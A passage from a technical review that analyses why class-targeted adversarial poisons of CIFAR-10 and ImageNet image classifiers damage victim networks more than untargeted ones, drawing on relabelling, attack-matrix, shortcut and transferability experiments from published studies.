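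Nakkiran's renaming argument also lets us use these figures to predict how well poisons would work. Subtracting one from every label turns accuracy on shifted labels into accuracy on true labels. A clean-label poison made from his special perturbations should therefore leave the victim at about 75.9% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for one made with ordinary PGD. So a perturbation can fool its crafting network almost every time and still be a poor poison, because the damage depends on whether it also fools other networks.

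The 40.4% also shows that planted features do not always outweigh visible content. When the perturbations came from only 10 steps of PGD, the new network classified images by their visible content more often than by the perturbation. Short searches also produced weak class-targeted poisons in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2022 experiments. A longer search presumably makes the planted pattern strong enough to outweigh the visible content.

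### Recognising cats without photographs of cats

In an appendix, Fowl and colleagues tested the features of a single class. They relabelled a class-targeted poison with its target classes, removed the photographs of cats and trained a network on the rest. The network still recognised cats in clean images. It had learned to do so from images of another class that the attack had perturbed toward cat, which would be airplanes under the mapping from $i$ to $i+3$.

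This result rules out an explanation that the other relabelling results leave open, that the network learns what cats look like from the cat photographs still in the training set. It is less surprising than it first appears, because cat photographs in a relabelled class-targeted poison never have the label "cat". With the same mapping they have the label "frog", so leaving them in would teach the network to classify cats as frogs. Removing them takes away that misleading label as well as information about what cats look like.

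### Poisons made with a robust network

If non-robust features make the poisons effective, poisons crafted on a network that hardly uses those features should be weak. Adversarial training produces such a network by training it on adversarial examples that are recomputed as it learns. When Fowl and colleagues crafted poisons on an adversarially robust network, the victim network reached 81.79% accuracy, compared with 90.52% under random noise and 6.25% under a poison from a standard network.

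The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues help explain the failure. When they used a robust network to perturb images toward class $y+1$, a new network trained on the relabelled images had 5.8% accuracy on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. With a standard network, accuracy was 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. Their explanation is that a small perturbation does not change a robust network's prediction, so the attack adds no non-robust feature strong enough to predict the target class, and the new network learns from the visible content instead. By the same renaming as before, a clean-label poison made with a robust network should leave the victim with about 65.5% accuracy, compared with 16.2% for one made with a standard network. These experiments limited the overall length of the perturbation, so the figures are not directly comparable with Fowl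 and colleagues' 81.79%, but they also suggest that a robust network makes a weaker poison.

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the network they were crafted on, but a new network trained on them still learns nothing about the target class. This evidence is needed because the failure of robust crafting networks could, on its own, mean only that an unsuccessful attack makes a bad poison.

### Useful features inside a failing network

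A victim network that has learned real features but associates them with the wrong classes should contain much of what it needs to classify clean images. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* They took a ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted poison, froze every layer except the last, which turns features into class scores, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. The resulting network reached 69.99% accuracy, compared with 35.97% when they applied the same procedure to a network with random, untrained features.

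Networks trained on a poison that adds one fixed pattern of random noise to each class reached 66.79% after the same repair, even though that poison contains no features of any wrong class. They reached that figure early in training, before they had come to rely on the noise, and their features became less useful afterwards. With the class-targeted poison, the features kept improving throughout training, even as the network's own accuracy on clean images fell below chance. This continued improvement is better evidence for planted features than the final 69.99%, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also attribute it to perturbations that correspond to features networks use for classification.

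The repair is more useful as a probe than as a defence, because a new network trained on the 5,000 clean images alone does better. Someone who knew the label mapping could correct every error that follows it without any clean images, by replacing each predicted class $k$ with $g(k)$. For example, every "airplane" prediction would become "cat".

### Wrong-class features in both kinds of poison

The fitting and relabelling experiments, which provide most of the numbers for the planted-feature argument, used the untargeted poison. Their accuracies with correct labels, from 6.11% to 10.98%, are identical to those for the untargeted attack at 8/255 on all five victims. Relabelling this poison recovered up to 78.98% accuracy, so an attack with no chosen target also adds useful features of wrong classes to its images. The 6.25% accuracy on clean images suggests the same, since the victim should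 have scored close to 10% if the untargeted perturbations had been meaningless to it.

Relabelling is more informative for the untargeted poison. Under a class-targeted attack that always succeeds, relabelling replaces each label $y$ with $g(y)$, which only renames the classes. The accuracy of the relabelled network should then equal the share of clean images that the original victim assigns to $g^{-1}(c)$, so the test would largely repeat what the heatmap shows. Under an untargeted attack, dog images can receive several different labels, so the relabelled dataset poses a different learning problem.

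The heatmaps, the missing-class test and the repaired last layer concern the class-targeted poison. Together with the relabelling results, they are strong evidence that victims of both attacks learn wrong-class features. They do not explain why the class-targeted poison is often more damaging, because they do not compare how well a victim can use those features under each attack. Without a fixed mapping, the cat pattern may go with several labels instead of always the same one, which could make it a less reliable clue.

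The relabelling results are also limited evidence about the difference, because Fowl and colleagues obtained them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the two poisons do almost equal damage. At 4/255, or on ImageNet, the untargeted poison leaves the victim much more accurate than the class-targeted one does. Relabelling both poisons in those settings could show whether the untargeted perturbations contain weaker features of the wrong classes, or equally strong features that the victim cannot link to a single label.

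## Which wrong classes untargeted attacks reach

A planted feature harms a victim network only if the network learns to associate the feature with a label. Class-targeted attacks make this association consistent by design, whereas in untargeted poisons it depends on which wrong classes the crafting network predicts.

### The attack matrix

Let the attack matrix entry $A_{ij}$ be the share of poisons from true class $i$ that the crafting network classifies as $j$. Every row adds up to one, and the diagonal is zero if the attack always succeeds. A fully successful class-targeted attack produces a matrix with a single 1 in each row and each column. An untargeted attack can fill the off-diagonal cells in many other ways.

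The link between feature and label would weaken in two cases. In *concentration*, the attack pushes many true classes into a few wrong ones. If dogs, deer and frogs all become cats, the cat feature appears under three labels. In *scattering*, the attack spreads one class over several wrong ones. If dogs become a mix of cats, horses and deer, no single feature marks the label "dog".

Scattering also makes classes share targets, because there are only as many targets as classes. If each class's images spread over five targets, the average target receives images from at least five classes.

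### Accuracy from the planted feature alone

Imagine a classifier that can detect which wrong class's feature a poisoned image contains, but nothing else about the image. When it detects the feature of class $j$, its best guess is the label that most often accompanies that feature. With $K$ classes of equal size, a share $A_{ij}/K$ of all images has label $i$ and feature $j$. The highest accuracy this classifier can reach on the poisoned images is therefore

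$$a=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\max_i A_{ij}.$$

A high value helps the poisoner because the victim model can fit the training set without using the visible content. The values below are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Classes | Where the attack sends the images | Feature-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each class to its own target | 100% |
| 10 | All classes to one common target | 10% |
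| 10 | Each class evenly over the nine wrong classes | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | Each class evenly over five neighbours, five classes per target | 20% |
| 1,000 | Twenty classes per target, in equal shares | 5% |

The second row assumes that the attack fails on the common target's own images. If the common target is cat and the attack also moves every cat photograph to some other class, the figure rises to 20%, because any image with another class's feature is then a cat photograph.

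When $m$ classes contribute equally to every target the attack reaches, the formula gives an accuracy of $1/m$, no matter how many targets each class has. So scattering lowers this accuracy only by making classes share targets. Complete scattering over ten classes is nearly as bad for the poisoner as sending every class to one target.

Even 20% is 200 times chance accuracy on ImageNet, so a shared feature can still be informative. But it leaves five possible labels, and the victim network needs other information to choose among them. It can learn to use the visible content, in which case it should keep some accuracy on clean images. Under a permutation, each feature corresponds to only one label, so the network doesn't need the visible content.

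The formula treats each image as containing one feature at full strength. A real perturbation may mix patterns from several classes, and the attack matrix records only the highest-scoring class.

### The label-space hypothesis

Fowl and colleagues attribute the weak untargeted result on ImageNet to its many classes, because untargeted attacks can produce "a concentrated attack matrix". The added features then do little to tell the labels apart, so the victim model may ignore them.

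Their appendix applies the same idea to differences between untargeted poisons. It shows the attack matrix of an untargeted CIFAR-10 poison that "well distributes" the targets, meaning that the attack does not send every class to the same target class. They suspect this is important for a successful attack.

Fowl and colleagues offer both ideas as hypotheses and do not test either separately. They do not show the ImageNet attack matrix or say how many classes the attacks reach. They also do not compare a concentrated poison with a well-distributed one of equal strength.

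Having many classes does not by itself explain concentration, because a thousand classes offer more possible targets than ten and so allow more spread. Concentration requires some classes to attract images from all over the dataset. The poisoner also needs each target to receive most of its images from one class, so an even distribution of targets is not enough. Complete scattering distributes the targets perfectly, but feature-only accuracy is still only 11.1% on ten classes.

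### Similar classes on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks push images into some wrong classes much more often than others. Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, attacked an ordinarily trained classifier with 20 steps of PGD. The classifier then labelled more than 40% of the dog images as cats and more than 40% of the cat images as dogs. An even spread would have put 11.1% in each wrong class.

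They explain this with the gradient of the loss. Let $z$ be the features that the network computes just before its last layer, $w_j$ the last layer's weight vector for class $j$, and $p_j$ the probability that the network gives to class $j$. For an image of class $i$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_z L=\sum_{j\neq i}p_j\,w_j-(1-p_i)\,w_i.$$

The first term moves the features toward every wrong class at once, giving the most weight to the most probable one. In the invented example of a photograph with 90% for dog, 6% for cat and 2% for horse, cat gets 60% of the weight. As the probability of cat grows over the next steps, so does its weight, so a wrong class that starts ahead tends to get further ahead. If only one wrong class had any probability, the untargeted attack would in effect target that class.

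Hou and colleagues keep only the first term because they assume the classifier is perfect on clean images. But $1-p_i$ is the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, so the second term is not negligible compared with the first. The second term moves the features away from the true class and from classes with similar weight vectors. The derivation may therefore overstate the pull toward similar classes, although the counts for cats and dogs show that this pull is strong in practice. The pull also depends on how the network was trained. When Hou and colleagues trained a classifier to separate similar classes better, the share of dog images classified as cats after the attack fell to 30.6%.

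*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) found similar pairs in 19 CIFAR-10 networks. Under a strong untargeted attack, the networks' average confusion matrix was largely symmetric and had only a few large values. The main pairs were cat and dog, car and truck, plane and ship, deer and frog, and deer and bird. Some of these classes look alike, while others mostly share a background, such as sky or water. However, all 19 networks were trained against adversarial examples, and robust networks are poor at crafting poisons, so an actual poison's confusion matrix may differ.

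An attack that swapped classes within pairs would be a class-targeted attack, since a swap is a permutation without a fixed point. Untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 partly do this. If 40% of each class's images moved to a single wrong class, and no two classes shared the same wrong class, feature-only accuracy would be at least 40%. The real figure could be lower, because deer seems to be a common target for both frog and bird. Still, these common targets may help explain why the untargeted poison does so well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without a label mapping.

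### Dominant labels on ImageNet

The clearest evidence that wrong predictions on ImageNet concentrate on a few classes comes from attacks that alter all images in the same way. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed a single perturbation that fools a network on most images (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016). For GoogLeNet, a perturbation of at most 10 levels per pixel changed the prediction on 78.9% of the validation images. They then drew a graph with an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ wherever most images of class $i$ became $j$. The graph had separate components, and most arrows in a component led to the same label. The algorithm was not instructed to target these "dominant labels". They suggest that such labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

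A more recent attack, from *Almost for Free* (2026), is even more concentrated. It alters images with a small filter that the attacker optimises on 1,000 examples. The paper reports that, in one setting, 39.1% of the successful attacks on an ImageNet ResNet ended in "window screen", and the next most common class received 1.6%. With a stronger distortion, "swing" received 20.1% and "mountain bike" 10.4%. An even spread would give each class 0.1%. The most common classes differed completely between the two settings, so they depend on the attack as well as on the network.

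Neither attack is a good model of an untargeted poison, which uses a different perturbation for each image. A shared perturbation has to work on both dogs and trucks, which favours labels that the network can predict for almost any image. It would also be useless as a label cue in a poisoned training set, because every image would contain the same pattern. This problem isn't visible in the attack matrix. If the same perturbation moves dogs and trucks into different classes, the formula would count that as a distinction between labels, even though the added pattern provides none.

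Perturbations shared across images, called universal perturbations, also contain weaker features. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, with random targets, on ten groups of ImageNet classes. A network trained on the relabelled images reached 74.5% accuracy on clean images when each image had its own perturbation, but only 23.2% when the perturbations were universal. Universal perturbations are therefore weak evidence about the features in an ordinary untargeted poison, and they cannot confirm that such poisons are concentrated.

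### Neighbouring classes on ImageNet

Attacks on individual images seem to favour similar classes instead. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) note in *FDA* that attacks that maximise the loss on ImageNet may only change the prediction from a hound to a terrier. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so one breed may have dozens of similar classes, whereas the dog class in CIFAR-10 has one obvious similar class, the cat.

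*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examines 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. The examples came from 19,025 source images, seven networks and two attacks, one of them PGD. About 71% were classified as one of the five classes that the fooled network had ranked highest for the clean image. Those five include the correct class, so each of these examples was assigned to one of only four wrong classes, out of 999 possible.

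Many examples also stayed within a family of related classes. Among the examples made from canine images, 84.6% ended up in another canine class. The figure was 71.4% for birds and 51.3% for felines, which have far fewer classes. Man-made objects followed a different pattern, with only 1.6% of the examples made from "mechanism" images staying in that family, though 63.8% still ended up in one of the top five classes for the clean image. The classes nearest to an image are therefore the ones the network confuses it with, which may not belong to the same dictionary family.

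These results suggest that untargeted attacks scatter images among neighbouring classes, but they do not show how many wrong classes the images of one class reach in total, because the top five classes can differ between two photographs of the same breed. Feature-only accuracy on the 130 canine classes would be 0.8% if the images of each class spread evenly over the other 129, and 20% if they spread evenly over only five neighbours. The share of images that stay within the canine family would be the same in both cases.

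The attacks also differed from those used to make poisons. According to *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), the group aimed each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class, with a PGD budget of 38/255. They checked the other networks after every step and saved the example with the smallest perturbation that fooled them. This favours images that have only just crossed into the nearest class. A poisoner uses a much smaller budget but continues for 250 steps, well after most images have crossed.

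Which wrong classes an attack reaches may depend a great deal on the attack's length. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, attacked four ImageNet networks directly and recorded how far the original label fell in each network's ranking. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, almost always swapped the first two classes and never pushed the original label below third place. PGD pushed it much further down, scoring between 0.68 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rises with the size of the fall, while DeepFool scored 0.02 on every network. So after PGD many wrong classes may outrank the true one, and the perturbation may contain traces of several of them. Results from minimal attacks are therefore an uncertain guide to poisons.

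Scattering among neighbours could explain the ImageNet result without any dominant labels. If the number of close neighbours matters more than the total number of classes, an untargeted poison should work better on ten ImageNet classes that form five similar pairs than on ten similar dog breeds. The label-space hypothesis does not predict this difference. Publishing the attack matrix of the original ImageNet poison would be a simpler first step, and would show whether the images concentrate in a few classes overall, scatter among neighbours or do both.

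### Varying only the mapping

A cleaner test would keep the crafting network, budget and number of PGD steps the same and change only how the poisoner chooses targets. One poison would use a random target for each image, so that the targets within a class are scattered. Others would give each class a single target, either a similar class or a dissimilar one, with no two classes sharing a target. All images would keep their correct labels, and the same kind of victim would train on each poison. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

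Research on attacks against trained classifiers already distinguishes between easy and hard target classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) tests the easiest wrong class for each image, a random one and the hardest one. For ImageNet, it approximates the easiest and hardest from a sample of 100 classes. These tests measure how hard a target class is to reach, but not what a new network learns from the perturbed images.

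A dissimilar target is usually harder to reach, which also complicates the poisoning experiment, because the same budget and number of steps may plant a weaker feature. Matching the crafting network's final confidence in the target would solve this problem, but the attacks would then need different budgets or numbers of steps. The experiment would have to report both comparisons, one at equal budget and steps and one at equal confidence.

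Existing measurements do not settle which kind of target leaves the strongest feature. Ganeshan and colleagues compared an ordinary untargeted attack with an attack toward the least likely class, both with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. On a ResNet-152, the least-likely attack moved the network's final features further from those of the clean image (a cosine distance of 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the untargeted attack). On Inception-V3, the untargeted attack moved them slightly further (0.51, compared with 0.49). They also argue that attacks toward a very different class can leave the original label with a comparatively high probability. A poison with distant targets might therefore contain a clear wrong-class feature but also keep much of the right one.

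One of Fowl and colleagues' variants comes close to a nearest-class poison. It replaces the cross-entropy loss with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the true class's score only with that of the highest-scoring wrong class. A ResNet-18 trained on this poison reached 48.40% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for the usual untargeted poison. The variant may have been less effective because it planted a weaker feature, rather than because it targeted nearby classes, since common versions of the loss stop changing once the wrong class leads by a set margin.

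Existing results don't show how different label mappings compare either. Wang and colleagues shifted the labels by one in their class-targeted attack, whereas Fowl and colleagues shifted them by three, but the two attacks also used different crafting procedures, so any difference in results could have causes other than the shift.

The ImageNet mapping suggests that a class-targeted poison does not need dissimilar targets. ImageNet's usual numbering places many related classes, such as dog breeds, side by side, so a shift by a small number often leads to a similar class. Fowl and colleagues illustrate their ImageNet poison with a hen perturbed toward ostrich, another bird. Ostrich comes directly after hen in that numbering, which fits a shift of one better than the stated shift of three. If most targets were this close, the class-targeted and untargeted poisons both moved many images to related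 classes, and they differed mainly in that the class-targeted poison used the same related class for every image of a given class.

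## Experiments that separate consistency from wrong-class content

A class-targeted poison adds a consistent feature to all images of a class, and that feature belongs to another class. Either the consistency or the wrong-class content could account for most of the damage. Tao and colleagues made five poisons that combine these two properties in different ways, although they did so to test a defence rather than to explain the attack.

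### Five poisons with the same budget

P1 is the class-targeted attack. P2 also perturbs each image separately, but it lowers the crafting network's loss on the correct label $y$, so the network assigns a photograph of a dog an even higher probability of being a dog.

P3 and P4 use one pattern for a whole class. For a target class $t$, P3 looks for the pattern that best pushes images in general toward $t$:

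$$\xi_t=\arg\min_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(F(x+\xi;\theta^*),t)\big].$$

It then adds $\xi_{g(y)}$ to every image labelled $y$. P4 instead adds a pattern for the correct class. P5 needs no crafting network, because it draws one random pattern per class, within the budget, and adds it to every image of that class.

The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on each poison at 8/255. Training on clean data gave 94.62%. Tao and colleagues did not test random noise that differs from image to image, so the figure for that noise comes from Fowl and colleagues, whose accuracy after training on clean data was almost the same.

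| | Toward a wrong class | Toward the correct class | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own perturbation for each image | 15.70 (P1) | 61.35 (P2) | 90.52 |
| One pattern for each class | 9.40 (P3) | 13.58 (P4) | 10.12 (P5) |

Tao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Consistency without wrong-class content

P5 reduced the victim's accuracy almost exactly to chance, although its patterns are unrelated to any class. They are *shortcuts*, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in clean test images. Random noise that varies from image to image does little harm. A consistent link between pattern and label is therefore enough to ruin a network's accuracy, even without wrong-class content.

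Sandoval-Segura and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2022. Their random patterns, which shift every colour value up or down by the full budget, reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.64%. Liu and colleagues tested whether networks use such patterns to predict the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on coarse random patterns that were similar within each class, then swapped the patterns between images. The network assigned 94.10% of the resulting images the label associated with their new pattern.

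Not every consistent pattern works. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave each class a uniform tint, the victim kept 74.79% accuracy. Each of the three colour channels could only go up or down, which allowed eight tints for ten classes, so some classes had to share one. By the formula for feature-only accuracy, the tints could identify at most 80% of the training images. But smooth random patterns, which can easily differ between all ten classes, still left the victim with 29% to 49% accuracy. To work, a pattern must also be easier for the network to learn than the visible content.

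This depends partly on the architecture. Tao and colleagues found that P5 failed on a DenseNet-121, whereas their other poisons transferred well to it. They suggest that this architecture is only slightly biased toward simple random patterns. Their test limited the perturbation's overall length to 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Uniform noise within 8/255 has a length of about 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image, so P5 might still work on a DenseNet-121 at that larger budget. At 8/255, Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison lowered the same architecture's accuracy to 6.22%. Features that separately trained networks tend to share may make a more dependable poison than an arbitrary pattern, but we can't conclude this from two tests with different budgets.

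### When each image has its own perturbation

In a class-targeted poison such as P1, the perturbations on two dog photographs differ pixel by pixel and share only their target class. P2's perturbations are consistent in the same sense, and Tao and colleagues made both poisons with 100 steps of the same size. P1 and P2 therefore differ mainly in content, and P1 left accuracy 45.7 points lower than P2 did.

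The victim's behaviour on clean images explains why. Tao and colleagues suggest that a network trained on P2 relies too much on the exaggerated features, which are much rarer in clean images. But when a clean dog photograph contains such a feature, it leads that network to the right answer, whereas it would lead a network trained on P1 to a wrong one. A simple mathematical model in their paper ranks the two poisons in the same order.

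Content matters much less when all images of a class share a pattern. Training on P3 gave an accuracy only 4.2 points lower than training on P4. If P4 uses P3's formula with $t=y$, as its description suggests, the two poisons contain the same ten patterns and differ only in which label goes with each. A network could then learn the patterns equally well from either poison. The network trained on P4 would do slightly better on clean images because any trace of a pattern in them points to the correct class.

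P3 and P5 differ by less than a point, so this comparison gives no sign that wrong-class content adds to the damage of a shared pattern. But both victims are already near chance, so further damage would hardly show. A smaller budget would be a better test.

Pushing images toward the correct class can do more damage than P2 does. Error-minimising noise, an earlier poison, also lowers the loss on correct labels, but the poisoner keeps training the network while computing the perturbations. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on it, accuracy was 32.83% with a separate perturbation for each image and 19.19% with one for each class. So part of the 45.7-point gap comes from P2's simple method.

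The five results show that consistency and wrong-class content can each do great damage. But none of the five poisons is untargeted, so the results do not measure how much a class-targeted poison gains from keeping its target fixed.

### Accuracy at chance and below chance

The two kinds of damage can leave different traces in the victim's accuracy. Suppose that a network has learned only a meaningless shortcut. Clean images lack the shortcut, so the network's predictions have no connection with their true classes. If it predicts class $c$ with probability $p_c$, its accuracy on a test set with $K$ equally large classes is

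$$\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\,p_c=\frac{1}{K}.$$

A network whose predictions don't depend on the true class scores 10% on CIFAR-10, even if it labels almost every image a frog. To score clearly lower, a network has to use information about the true class wrongly, as it does when it has learned to associate the features of one class with the label of another.

Now suppose that the network follows the planted feature on a share $q$ of clean images, recognises a share $r$ from their visible content and guesses on the rest. The planted feature always gives a wrong answer, so the expected accuracy is

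$$r+\frac{1-q-r}{K}.$$

The 7.25% accuracy under the class-targeted poison in Fowl and colleagues' experiments fits $q=27.5\%$ and $r=0$ as well as it fits $q=72.5\%$ and $r=5\%$. Accuracy below chance is therefore a sign that the network uses wrong-class features, but it doesn't measure how often.

Accuracy above chance does not rule out planted wrong-class features. P1's 15.70% is what the formula gives if the network follows the planted feature on 78% of clean images and recognises another 15%. Only a table of the victim network's mistakes could distinguish this from a network that has learned a meaningless shortcut and a little visible content. Fowl and colleagues' heatmaps give one for their own class-targeted poison, but Tao and colleagues report only accuracy for P1.

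P3's 9.40% is also hard to interpret. Random guessing on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.3 points, so P3's single run is about two standard errors below chance. Its shared patterns should contain wrong-class features, but perhaps only weak ones, as Park and colleagues' work on universal perturbations suggests. Fowl and colleagues' 7.25% is about nine standard errors below chance, which is too far to be random variation.

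Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2022 results fit the diagnostic well. They trained a ResNet-18 on 25 poisons, 14 of them made of random patterns. The lowest accuracy under any random pattern was 11.45%. Only the class-targeted poison made with 250 steps of PGD gave a final accuracy below 10%, at 8.15%.

### Treatments that remove one poison but not the other

Liu and colleagues altered poisoned training images in several ways, and their results are further evidence that random patterns and class-targeted perturbations differ in content. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for the coarse random patterns and the class-targeted poison.

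| Treatment of the training images | Random patterns | Class-targeted poison |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 23.92 | 19.11 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 82.79 | 19.38 |
| Shuffled colour channels | 73.04 | 13.56 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 34.72 | 78.69 |

Colour changes removed most of the harm from the random patterns but none from the class-targeted poison. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, had nearly the opposite effect. The class-targeted features are therefore probably fine patterns of light and dark, while the random patterns probably depend on colour over larger areas. The poisons had different kinds of perturbation budget, which may affect the size of these differences but would not easily explain why each treatment weakened a different poison more.

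Random patterns can also be easy to disrupt without changing colour. When Tao and colleagues added random noise to the images during training, accuracy rose from 10.12% to 27.56% under P5, and by about two points at most under the other four poisons.

### Attack strength and transferability

A rival explanation is that class-targeted perturbations are stronger attacks. This is unlikely if strength means raising the crafting network's loss on the true label, because the untargeted attack maximises that loss. Strength could also mean transferability, the ability to fool networks other than the crafting network.

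In 2022 Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared how well poisons transfer with how much damage they do. They trained four networks of different architectures on clean CIFAR-10 and measured how many images from each poison these networks misclassified. They then trained a new ResNet-18 on each poison. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives accuracy at the end of training.

| Poison | ResNet-18 fooled | Average of four networks fooled | Accuracy after training on the poison |
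|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern for each class | 8.35 | 12.14 | 11.64 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 14.24 | 17.34 | 61.84 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 83.90 | 80.26 | 11.59 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 95.55 | 91.70 | 8.15 |
| PGD with momentum, 10 steps | 38.40 | 33.63 | 25.27 |
| PGD with momentum, 100 steps | 53.18 | 41.46 | 14.58 |
| PGD with momentum, 250 steps | 48.70 | 38.12 | 12.36 |
| Recolouring | 94.95 | 59.64 | 86.93 |
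| Recolouring and warping | 99.97 | 84.52 | 83.37 |
| Recolouring, warping and PGD | 100.00 | 91.13 | 80.00 |

The last attack in the table replaces colours throughout the image, shifts pixels slightly and then adds a PGD perturbation. It fooled the ResNet-18 on every image, yet a network trained on its images still reached 80.00% accuracy. The 250-step PGD attack fooled slightly fewer images, but training on them gave only 8.15% accuracy. The random patterns fooled hardly any network but were among the most damaging poisons. Across all ten poisons, average transferability and final accuracy are practically unrelated (rank correlation 0.02).

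Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks do not necessarily make stronger poisons. This holds across different types of attack but not within one type. Among the six PGD attacks, with and without momentum, those that transferred better generally left lower accuracy (rank correlation −0.94). All six are targeted and have the same budget, although the 10-step and 100-step attacks without momentum used a ResNet-50 as the crafting network and the other four used a ResNet-18.

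Unlike these six, the recolouring attacks do not respect the 8/255 limit, and the paper does not specify whether they had a fixed target for each class. If they had none, inconsistent targets could partly explain why they made poor poisons. Their failure shows that fooling other networks is not enough to make a good poison, but it does not show what they lacked.

### More steps of optimisation

The method used to find the perturbation still matters. Fowl and colleagues varied the number of steps in the untargeted attack and tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The table gives each victim model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

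| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 65.32 | 76.35 | 47.50 | 59.44 | 74.77 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 25.10 | 16.53 | 18.51 | 18.91 | 15.29 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 16.06 | 9.87 | 11.66 | 13.42 | 10.38 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |

Each increase in the number of steps lowered every victim's accuracy. All five victims scored above chance after 50 steps, but four scored clearly below it after 250. By the diagnostic above, a longer search not only hides the visible content but also makes the victims use wrong-class features more or visible content less.

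The extra steps more likely help by strengthening the planted feature, or by making it more useful to other networks, than by fooling the crafting network more often. In Nakkiran's experiment, ten steps already fooled the crafting network on 99.6% of images. Either change to the feature would also explain why transferability and damage rise together among the PGD attacks.

Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps for both kinds of poison in their main comparison, so a longer search cannot explain the class-targeted poison's advantage at 4/255 or on ImageNet. The class-targeted perturbations could still transfer better after the same number of steps, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured transferability only for targeted PGD attacks. Measuring the transferability of an untargeted poison as well, at a budget where the two poisons clearly differ, would test this.

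## Measurements of the perturbations and of training

A victim model's final accuracy is only indirect evidence about the feature a poison plants. Several groups have examined the feature more closely by fitting simple classifiers to the perturbations, comparing the features of clean and poisoned images, tracking accuracy during training, and testing defences. Most of these studies cover only one kind of poison.

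### Linear separability of the perturbations

For each class, a linear classifier multiplies every colour value of an image by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the class with the highest total. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with ten classes the classifier has 30,720 weights. It cannot recognise a dog by the arrangement of its parts, and it fits only about half of the clean training images.

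To test whether perturbations are linearly separable, an experimenter subtracts each clean image from its poisoned copy, gives the resulting perturbation the image's correct label, and trains a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. If the classifier classifies them all correctly, a weighted sum of colour values is enough to predict the label.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran this test on both adversarial poisons in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. The linear classifier fitted 100% of the class-targeted perturbations and 91.5% of the untargeted ones, compared with 49.9% of clean images. It also fitted 100% of the perturbations from three other availability poisons. Yu and colleagues conclude that all these poisons work as linear shortcuts, which the victim network learns instead of the visible content. They also generated perturbations that are linearly separable by design,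 and report that these do as much damage as the earlier attacks. Generating them for ImageNet takes seconds, whereas recent attacks needed dozens of hours.

A weighted sum can separate the class-targeted perturbations perfectly, even though the attack computes a different one for every image, because it can detect a very weak regularity. Suppose that the dog perturbations share a template, and that each colour value moves in the template's direction in 55% of them and in the opposite direction in 45%. A single colour value then barely helps predict the label. Over 3,072 independent values, however, agreements with the template outnumber disagreements by about 307 on average, more than five standard deviations above the zero expected from unrelated noise. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the real margin would be smaller.

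The untargeted perturbations are less consistent than the class-targeted ones, as expected without a label mapping. But 91.5% is still far above the feature-only accuracy of about 40% estimated earlier for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, so the untargeted perturbations must contain other information about the label.

The push away from the true class may help explain how an untargeted poison can lower accuracy below chance without a fixed target. This push is part of the gradient whichever wrong class the network predicts. If the attack weakens the dog features in every dog image, a victim network can learn to associate weak dog features with the label "dog". It would then tend to give a clean dog image another label, because the dog features in that image are strong. The perturbations may also contain traces of the images used to compute them. Neither explanation has direct experimental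 support yet.

The difference between 91.5% and 100% also explains little of the difference in damage. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the two poisons lower accuracy about equally. The same test on ImageNet, where the class-targeted poison does far more damage, would be more informative.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed in 2023 that a strong poison does not need linearly separable perturbations. In their autoregressive perturbations, a fixed rule for each class computes every pixel from its neighbours, starting from random values, so images of one class share a rule but not a pattern. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poison reached only 13.77% accuracy. A small convolutional network can separate the perturbations, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity in a broader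 sense matters more than linearity.

Linear separability does not guarantee a strong poison. The smooth random patterns were fixed and different for each of the ten classes, which made them easy to separate linearly, but victim models trained with them still reached 29% to 49% accuracy.

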